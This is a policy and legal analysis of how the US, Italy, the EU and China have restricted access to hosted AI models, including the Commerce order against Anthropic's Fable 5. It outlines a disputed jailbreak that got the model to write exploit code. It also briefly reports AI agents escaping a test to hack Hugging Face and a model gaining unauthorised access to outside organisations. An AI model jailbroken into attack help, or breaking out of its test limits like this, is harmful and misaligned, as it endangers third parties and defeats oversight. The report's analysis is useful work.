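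This is probably the government's best legal argument, but it fits a narrower order better than the one Lutnick sent. Commerce could, for example, have required a licence for specified types of attack code and left Anthropic to block them. Under the existing rules, the case that ordinary use of a hosted model is not an export seems considerably stronger. No court appears to have decided the question.

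Anthropic's customers might also rely on the protection in US sanctions law for "informational materials", such as books and films. The Harvard essay says the export regulations lack this limit. However, Commerce cannot use section 4817 to control technology described in the part of sanctions law that contains the protection. If a court accepted that a model or its answers are informational materials, one of Lutnick's two grounds might not hold.

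### The disputed jailbreak

Lutnick's letter referred to the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic complained that it gave no specifics. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave a fuller explanation, which Rozenshtein recounts. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result as giving a cyber weapon "operability" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

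Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its first statement, it said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release.

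Anthropic gave more detail on June 30. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The first statement had not mentioned this code. Anthropic then gave the same exploitation task to eight other models, and all of them could do it, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

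If those tests are sound, cutting off foreigners from Fable 5 did very little to keep this ability from China's military, which could have used a Chinese model. But the tests cover only what appeared in Amazon's report, not what a determined attacker could have obtained by developing the technique further, and the government might reasonably have worried about that. Anthropic also had a strong financial interest in describing the jailbreak as minor. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which gives its description some support.

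Kessler told the House committee that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and denied that the order was based on a phone call. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Commerce does not appear to have published the evaluation, so outsiders have only general statements from officials to compare with Anthropic's detailed account.

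Anthropic wrote that the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar in an essay earlier that month, with outside experts to assess the risks and protections against political favouritism. Anthropic's objection was therefore to how Commerce used this power and to its evidence for doing so.

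### Objections to the process

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The shutdown was meant to keep hacking tools from foreign spies, but it also cut off Americans who were fixing the software those spies attack.

The four House members were more concerned with the standard Commerce had applied. They sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other models, particularly open-weight ones, had the same ability and whether Commerce had tested them the same way. They also asked when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether the company had a chance to fix it, and what it would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. A company that receives such a letter needs that last answer most urgently, and Anthropic had to find it through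 two weeks of meetings.

An emergency can justify issuing an order before holding a hearing. If a jailbreak had given foreign agencies a powerful new weapon, they could have used it during a month of hearings. But the hearing should still take place as soon as it can be held. After June 12, Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, and no independent body reviewed the evidence. The process would have been fairer, and almost as fast, if the order had expired after, say, ten days unless the department gave written reasons that a judge could examine.

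Some critics suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having thrown the company out. A federal district judge found that the Pentagon's actions were unlawful retaliation, but a divided appeals panel in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

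None of this proves why Commerce acted. Officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models, which supports the suspicion. But later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Such suspicions are hard to settle when orders come in secret letters to individual companies, because outsiders cannot check whether the government treats similar companies alike.

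Members of both parties raised related complaints at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before it paid for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not mean more national security. He expected AI companies to use the voluntary process in President Trump's June 2 executive order, and said they now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not. Companies may feel pressure to take part in the process as a result, even though it is voluntary.

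### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

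Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction blocking it in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. The company also argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and raised the argument about informational materials.

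The models returned eight days after Legion sued. There has been no public sign since of a ruling, dismissal or withdrawal. The government could argue that the case is moot because there is no longer an order to cancel. Legion could answer that Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. Courts sometimes continue with such a case so that a defendant cannot escape judgment by pausing the conduct and resuming it later.

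Anthropic had several reasons to let someone else challenge the order in court. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed those plans. A lawsuit would also probably have taken longer than the negotiations did. The legal question is difficult to settle because the company with the most evidence is also under the most pressure to compromise, and once it does, its customers may have nothing left to sue over.

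### What Anthropic agreed to

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

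Anthropic promised to give designated government partners early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners could test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale considers how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

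As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two criteria. A shared scale might have helped the two sides discuss the problem before June 12. But Anthropic proposed these criteria after the event, and they favor its position. A government that cares most about the worst thing a model could do might weigh them differently.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because repeated attempts with one technique tend to fail for the same reason, and Anthropic retains data on Fable 5 partly to notice such attempts. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

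When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploitation code. If the comparison is right, the user may still get much the same help from Opus 4.8, depending on that model's own safeguards. The fix would then do little to reduce the danger from this technique, mostly because there was little to begin with.

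The new classifier also applies to all users, regardless of nationality. This is sensible, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak as a foreign spy, but it shows how poorly the order matched the problem. Commerce was worried about a weakness in a filter, and the law it used deals with foreign buyers and destinations. Commerce had no general power to order an AI company to repair a safeguard, so it cut off foreign users until the company fixed the filter.

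### Customers outside the United States

Foreign customers had no part in the negotiations. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, was among those who lost access. It had worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and, according to The Next Web, was still evaluating the models when it lost access. The order therefore interrupted an allied government's search for the kind of weakness that had alarmed US officials.

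Foreign defenders also waited longer for Mythos 5. The June 26 approval covered organisations in the United States. When the licence requirement ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for Project Glasswing's international members. Anthropic no longer legally needed a licence to serve them, but it had just promised to cooperate more closely with a department that could reimpose the controls.

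Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. A European company could protect itself from a letter sent only to Anthropic by switching to another American supplier, but BIS could send that supplier the same letter. Hosting the service in Europe would not help either, because Lutnick's order bound Anthropic wherever its computers were and also covered transfers within a foreign country. A German company using Fable 5 through a data centre in Frankfurt would have lost access on the same evening as everyone else.

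## European regulators: Italy's blocking orders and the EU AI Act

Three years before Lutnick's letter, Italy also cut its residents off from a hosted model by writing to a single company. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks.

### The 2023 order against ChatGPT

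The order followed a leak on March 20 that exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. But most of the Garante's objections were to how ChatGPT normally worked. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train the model. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI had no filter to check users' ages, although it offered the service only to people over 13. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, restates these grounds.

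According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the GDPR lets an authority limit a company's use of personal data, and the limit on OpenAI took effect as soon as the company received the Garante's order. OpenAI blocked the site in Italy because it could not answer a question from someone there without processing that person's data. The Garante had not told internet providers to block it.

The order covered people located in Italy, whatever their nationality. This made it much easier to apply than Lutnick's order, because OpenAI only needed to check network addresses. The block did not cover every product that runs on OpenAI's technology, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, kept working in Italy throughout.

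On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI made a list of changes, most of them by April 30. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training even if they had never used ChatGPT, and ask users their age. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15. ChatGPT came back on April 28, with a form for Europeans who wanted to object to training and an age question for Italian users. The form gave people a practical way to object, but the age question was less effective because it stops only children who answer honestly.

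### The fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it started training, had told people too little about how it used their data, had not reported the March 2023 leak to the Garante and had no system for checking ages. It also found that OpenAI had not run the information campaign properly, and it ordered a new one lasting six months. ThePrint reported OpenAI's complaint that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period.

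On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the city's civil court, annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The case depended on which country's authority was in charge. A company with its main European office in one EU country normally answers to that country's authority on matters that affect people in several EU countries. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. It then set up an Irish subsidiary, and on February 15, 2024, the Irish authority confirmed that it was now the lead authority, three weeks after the Garante had opened its penalty proceedings.

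The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were over by then. Judge Damiana Colla disagreed, ruling that an authority keeps a case only if it makes its final decision before the company's circumstances change. The Garante did not decide until November, so the judge found that it should have sent the file to Ireland, as other national authorities had done.

The judgment did not affect the 2023 order. The GDPR lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, even when another authority is leading the case. An authority outside Ireland can therefore restrict ChatGPT quickly, but would have trouble fining OpenAI for what it found. In this case the restriction also achieved more than the fine, because OpenAI changed its service within a month to get its Italian users back.

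### What the ban did to Italian programmers

The ban began suddenly and applied to one country, so economists could use it to measure the effects of losing ChatGPT. Three analyses use public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each compares the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same days. If output fell by 8% in Italy and 2% in France, for example, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of 6 percentage points.

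In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked releases by about 8,200 users. A release is a finished version of a program that developers publish for others to install. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered.

This figure is a poor guide to how much harm the ban did. Only about 2.4% of these users published a release on any given day, so a fall of 1.2 percentage points is a 50% drop. Broader measures of their output showed no statistically significant change. Programmers with no listed organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

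A year later, the two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 users and found that the block had no significant overall effect on output. Italians did close fewer issues (reported bugs and requested changes). Less experienced programmers became more productive at first. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes over the four days. The economists' explanation is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in early 2023, and beginners lost time on errors they couldn't spot. They could not rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction. They also counted anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced, which would include experienced programmers with new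 accounts.

Four days may be too short to judge a tool that people use for projects lasting weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered four months and found a loss.

| Analysis | Users | Days compared | Main result for Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | About 8,200 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days before and two after | About 50% fewer releases among users with a listed organisation |
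| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant overall change in output; less experienced users produced more |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban and four weeks after | Productivity down 6.4% |

Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers took up new programming languages 8.4% less during the ban, and reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more once ChatGPT returned. Novices, who had gained from the ban in the second study, lost the most productivity in this one. This study's longer period better suits a month-long ban, but it also leaves more time for unrelated differences between the countries to affect the result. A productivity loss of around 6% seems the most useful estimate for 2023. Today's models do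 far more of a programmer's work, so the same ban would probably reduce productivity much more now.

Many Italians looked for a way around the block. On the first working day of the ban, Italian Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs) were 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky expected based on the other EU countries, and over the week they averaged about 21 points higher. These points are on an index that Google scales to each country's own peak. The economists had no daily figures for VPN use, but they did have them for Tor, a free network that hides where a user is. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

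These numbers show that people tried to evade the block, but not how many succeeded. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, so the ban probably held better in offices than at home. A block that some people can evade is reasonable for a privacy order, which only had to change OpenAI's behaviour, but it would be a bad way to keep a dangerous model from a few determined people.

### The 2025 order against DeepSeek

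In late January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected, where they kept it and whether they used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

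DeepSeek's legal position was weak. The GDPR covers companies anywhere that offer goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU, and the DeepSeek app had been available in Italian app stores. But the companies had no Italian office and did not negotiate with the Garante as OpenAI had.

DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order. This stopped most new installations, but people could reportedly still use the website or an app they had already installed. Italians evidently still had access that June, when Italy's competition authority opened a case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers might be false. DeepSeek did cooperate with that authority, which closed the case after the company promised better warnings.

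The Garante got much less from DeepSeek than from OpenAI, although it used the same power. OpenAI carried out the 2023 block itself because it wanted to return to the Italian market. When a company refuses to comply, an authority has to turn to intermediaries between the company and its users. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide what to do. None of these measures affects people who download DeepSeek's weights and run the model themselves.

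### The AI Act's powers over models

The EU's AI Act gives regulators a way to act against a model that is good at hacking, whereas the GDPR offers no obvious way because it deals with personal data. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as Claude or GPT-6) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission supervises these models directly through its AI Office, so regulators don't have to settle which country is in charge, the question that decided the OpenAI case.

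The Commission normally starts by asking for documents and information under Article 91. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because the AI Office can't judge a company's compliance without knowing what its model can do.

If a provider's answers are insufficient, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to test the model itself. The office can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its API or by other means, including the source code.

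An ordinary API account would not be enough for a serious test, because the company's filters might refuse the evaluators' questions or suspend them for asking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore allows the Commission to ask for any level of access that the company's own employees have, including to the weights and the machines that host the model. The company must also remove restrictions that would seriously hinder the test. The Commission can make the company stop logging what the evaluators do, which prevents it from learning the test questions and preparing for them. However, if somebody stole the evaluators' login, the company would have fewer records to help it detect the theft.

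Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". All three kinds of request must be "necessary and appropriate", but only a request to reduce a risk must also follow an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the company, and promises the company makes in them can become binding.

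A company that ignores a request from the European Commission can be fined. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to refusing access for an evaluation or giving misleading answers. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company what it has found and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

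The procedural rules also let the Commission act faster in urgent cases involving serious risks to health, safety or other public interests. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings, and it needs only an initial finding that the company broke the Act. A company could plausibly object that the two clauses on which the Commission based these rules let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, but don't mention temporary bans. The Commission could answer that a power to withdraw a model would be of little use if it always came too late. No court has had to decide this yet.

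### When the powers began and how the Commission has used them

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27 and postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, but not the powers over models. Those powers, in Articles 92, 93 and 101, began on August 2, 2026. The amended Article 113 sets that date for all provisions without their own, including Articles 92 and 93, and excludes Article 101 from the earlier start in 2025. The rules on access and interim measures followed on August 10.

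The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than thirty companies and covered safety and copyright, TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). In September, asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

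Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report.

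Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models on the EU market, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation. The Commission has a better case if the same model was on sale in Europe, or if the incident shows that the company's safeguards for its European products are inadequate. Asking for the facts is a sensible way to find out whether either condition is met.

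By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission did not appear to have evaluated a model under Article 92, requested a restriction or fined anyone. Four months is a short time for a regulator, but staffing may also slow it down. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly one person for each company that received a letter. Thoroughly testing a single leading model could occupy much of the team for weeks.

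### A restriction on a model sold through a cloud

The Commission has not yet restricted a model, so the following case is hypothetical. A developer in San Francisco sells its model through an American cloud company's marketplace, and an insurer in Lyon uses the model to answer customers' questions about claims. The Commission decides that the model gives too much help with cyberattacks and asks the developer to stop offering the model in the EU until it fixes the problem.

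Only the developer has to obey, because Article 93 is addressed to "providers", meaning the companies that put models on the market. The developer's lack of a French office makes no difference, because the Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it whom the Commission can contact. The marketplace and the insurer would be affected through their contracts.

| Company | Duty under Article 93 | What it can do | What it can miss |
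|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must carry out the restriction or risk a fine | Close its own API to EU customers; tell the marketplace to do the same; supply a stricter filter | Who the marketplace's customers are |
| Cloud marketplace | None directly | Switch the model off for accounts registered in the EU and in its European data centres | An EU firm that uses a foreign subsidiary's account |
| Insurer in Lyon | None directly | Move its chatbot to another model | Very little, since it knows its own customers |

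The developer can close its own API to European accounts within hours. On a marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the models, it would have to instruct the cloud company to close access and wait for it to do so. If the cloud company were slow, the Commission could fine the developer only if the developer had been at least negligent, so prompt and clear instructions would be a good defence.

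If the cloud company switched the model off only in its Paris data centre, the insurer's software could send the same requests to a data centre in Virginia. The cloud company would do better to identify customers by their registered address and tax number, which it already has for billing. This would still miss an insurer that owned a New York subsidiary and sent its French claims through the subsidiary's account. The Commission would have to specify whether its restriction covered that arrangement, and the cloud company would probably learn of the arrangement only if the insurer disclosed it.

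A narrower restriction might work better. The insurer needs help with claims forms, so it would hardly notice a filter that blocked requests to write attack code. The developer could supply the filter, and the marketplace could run it only for European customers. This would deal with the Commission's concern and disrupt the Lyon insurer much less, though an attacker could get around it by opening an account outside the EU.

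Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same for a hosted model, because the developer can do both by refusing further requests from a customer such as an insurer. If people had downloaded the model's weights, recall would involve much more and be much less effective. The EU AI Act also exempts some open-source models from some of its documentation requirements.

### The EU's ban on AI services for Russia

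The AI Act lets the Commission act against a model. The EU can also use sanctions to exclude particular customers from all models. On October 23, 2025, it adopted its nineteenth package of sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine. The package bans supplying AI services to the Russian government and to companies and other organisations established in Russia. These services include access to models and to platforms for training or running them. The package also bans supplying high-performance computing, so a Russian company can't get around the rule by renting European chips and running its own model.

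The ban binds companies incorporated in the EU, EU citizens wherever they are, and anyone else for business they do at least partly in the EU. It therefore covers the French AI developer Mistral and OpenAI's Irish subsidiary wherever they operate. An American company that served a Moscow bank entirely from California would probably fall outside the ban, but using a data centre in Frankfurt would be risky. The largest American developers already refuse Russian customers under their own policies.

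The ban does not cover private individuals. Under this rule, a student in Moscow can use a European chatbot, but her university cannot buy it for her. A provider that blocks every Russian network address does more than the ban requires, but it may do so because it can't easily tell whether someone with a personal account is using the account for an employer.

To comply, a provider has to find out where its business customers are established, which a company registry can usually show. This is simpler than Anthropic's ownership test. A Cypriot firm with a Russian owner is established in Cyprus, so the provider can serve it unless the firm passes the service on to its parent in Moscow. The ban also covers indirect supply, so providers need contract terms that forbid resale to Russia and a way to detect resellers who ignore them. EU sanctions law protects companies that did not know, and had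 no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the rules. A provider that was deceived after checking the registry would have a defence, but it would find it much harder to claim ignorance if it had ignored daily traffic from Moscow on a Cypriot account.

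## China's registration of AI services

China requires companies to assess most public AI services and report them to the state before launch, whereas Italy's Garante acted against ChatGPT and DeepSeek after Italians had started using them. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办) and six other agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August.

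### Filing and registration

The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company that offers a model through an API counts as a provider, as does one that runs a chatbot website. *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English translation, requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The Measures do not define this phrase. A general chatbot clearly fits, but a tool that removes the background from photos might not. A company that wrongly assumes it is exempt risks a penalty, so cautious companies have a reason to file even if they may not need to.

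A company that offers its own model must complete a filing with the national CAC. An app or feature that calls an already filed model through an API needs only a registration with a local CAC branch. 朱 and 吕 (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Jincheng Tongda, explain in *企业AI备案了吗？* that a filing usually has to describe the model's origin, training data, abilities and safeguards in some detail. A registration relies on that filing and mainly identifies who runs the app, which model it calls and how the operator will keep it safe.

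| What someone in China does | Procedure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lets staff use a chatbot at work | None | The employer offers nothing to the public |
| Runs a public app that calls a filed model | Local registration | The model already has a filing |
| Runs a public app on a filed model after substantially retraining it | Probably filing | The company may now control a separate model |
| Puts an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and opens it to the public | Filing | Nobody has filed the model |
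| Runs a downloaded model at home | None | There is no public service |

### What the assessment tests

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out what an assessment should cover. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and damaging the country's image. Another nine are types of discrimination. The rest include leaking trade secrets, invading privacy and giving badly wrong answers in fields such as medicine.

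The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model and has people check the answers. It also checks the answers to at least 1,000 questions with keywords and classifiers. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard applies this threshold to the model's raw answers, so a company cannot meet it by filtering the output.

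A weakness of the 90% threshold is that it applies to all the questions together, so a model can pass while failing every question on one risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum 50 on a risk, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and passed everything else would score 97.5%.

A model could also do well by refusing every difficult question, so the company has to test refusals separately. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of clearly unacceptable questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The second sample comes from a list that includes questions about China's system, history and heroic martyrs, so a general chatbot can't pass by refusing every question about China.

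The 31 risks do not explicitly include cyberattacks or biological weapons, although a broad category such as endangering national security could cover them. The Chinese standard mainly covers the content a model produces, whereas American providers and officials have worried mostly about what people could do with a model's help.

### One app, from application to launch

Suppose the chemistry tutoring firm were in Hangzhou and built its app on a filed Chinese model, writing its own instructions for the model and connecting it to a collection of textbooks. According to 朱 and 吕, neither step would normally change the model's status, so the firm would apply to the local branch of the CAC for registration. Officials might ask for more documents before completing the registration.

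The firm must then show users the name of the model its app uses and a filing or launch number, either in a prominent place or on the product page, under 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), the CAC's notice of November 20. App stores can check this too. Huawei has added a review of AI filings and content labels to its store, according to 新华社's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

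After launch, the firm has to handle complaints, label AI-generated content and remove illegal answers. If it discovers a student using the app for something illegal, it must take action, such as a warning or suspension, keep the records, and report the case to the authorities. An American provider has much less freedom to voluntarily give the police what its users write.

Whether the firm must file is less clear if it retrains the model on thousands of exam answers. 朱 and 吕 found no published threshold at which retraining requires a filing. They would consider whether the weights have changed, whether the model has substantially different abilities, and whether the firm now controls it independently. A small firm would be wise to ask the local branch before paying for the training.

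By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps or features had completed a registration. Six months earlier the totals were 868 and 530, so filings had grown by 43% and registrations by 80%. Some of that growth is probably due to a campaign against unregistered apps that the CAC started in April.

### What happens to services that skip the process

The April 2023 draft of the Measures included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the agencies dropped it from the final version (Library of Congress, 2023). Other Chinese laws on data and network security still carry their own penalties. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to fix the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Because regulators have these powers, a filing works much like a licence,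 even though it may sound like a simple notification.

In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. Only 988 services had filed and 598 apps had registered by the end of June, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The gap suggests that the official lists cover only a small part of the market, but the campaign also covered other offences, such as missing labels and deliberately corrupted training data, so the total doesn't show how many products had skipped filing or registration.

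The CAC described two AI cases in a list of enforcement cases on September 15, 2026 (republished by 新华网, *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例*, 2026). A company in Jiangsu ran two websites as "API transfer stations", passing users' questions on to several large models, without having carried out a security assessment. The CAC's local branch warned the company and ordered it to fix the problem and deal strictly with the staff responsible. In Sichuan, a company offered chat and image generation through a mini-program inside the messaging app WeChat. It had also not completed an assessment or labelled AI-generated content. Regulators ordered the company to take the mini-program offline.

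朱 and 吕 describe a company that used an API to add a model to its product and assumed that the developer's filing for the model was enough. Local inspectors disagreed and made the company go through the filing process itself.

### How China keeps foreign models out

The final Measures added an article on services provided to the Chinese public from abroad. If such a service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC notifies other bodies, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures". The Measures don't specify these, but the obvious one is blocking connections to the service. This lets the CAC act against a foreign company that ignores it.

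A Chinese company can still pass requests on to a blocked foreign service, but the registration rules make this harder. Only apps that call a filed model can register, so an app built on an unfiled foreign model would need a full filing. Its operator would struggle to describe the training data of another company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude many Chinese customers, so an operator who obeyed both Chinese and US rules would have little chance of offering their models.

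The Jiangsu websites were in the same business as the transfer stations that resell Claude and GPT. But the CAC did not name the models or describe any of them as foreign, and a reseller offering only Chinese models could have received the same warning. The case is good evidence that regulators pursue resellers who skip the assessment, but much weaker evidence that they are cracking down on foreign models in particular.

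### Announcement No. 48 on technology exports

The CAC's rules cover services for people in China, while a separate proposal would restrict exports of AI technology. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (Announcement No. 48, 商务部, 2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters.

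The ministries would ban the export of 14 of the 40, including technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of the other 26, including AI tools that help find software flaws. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson gave these examples in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster 央视新闻. The new catalogue entries were still a draft, open for public comment until November 15.

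A separate duty to register exports took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must register the export with the Commerce Ministry, even if the deal was already under way on October 16. This applies when the company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other situations by notice. The company must report who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at roughly what price, but the announcement sets out no approval step.

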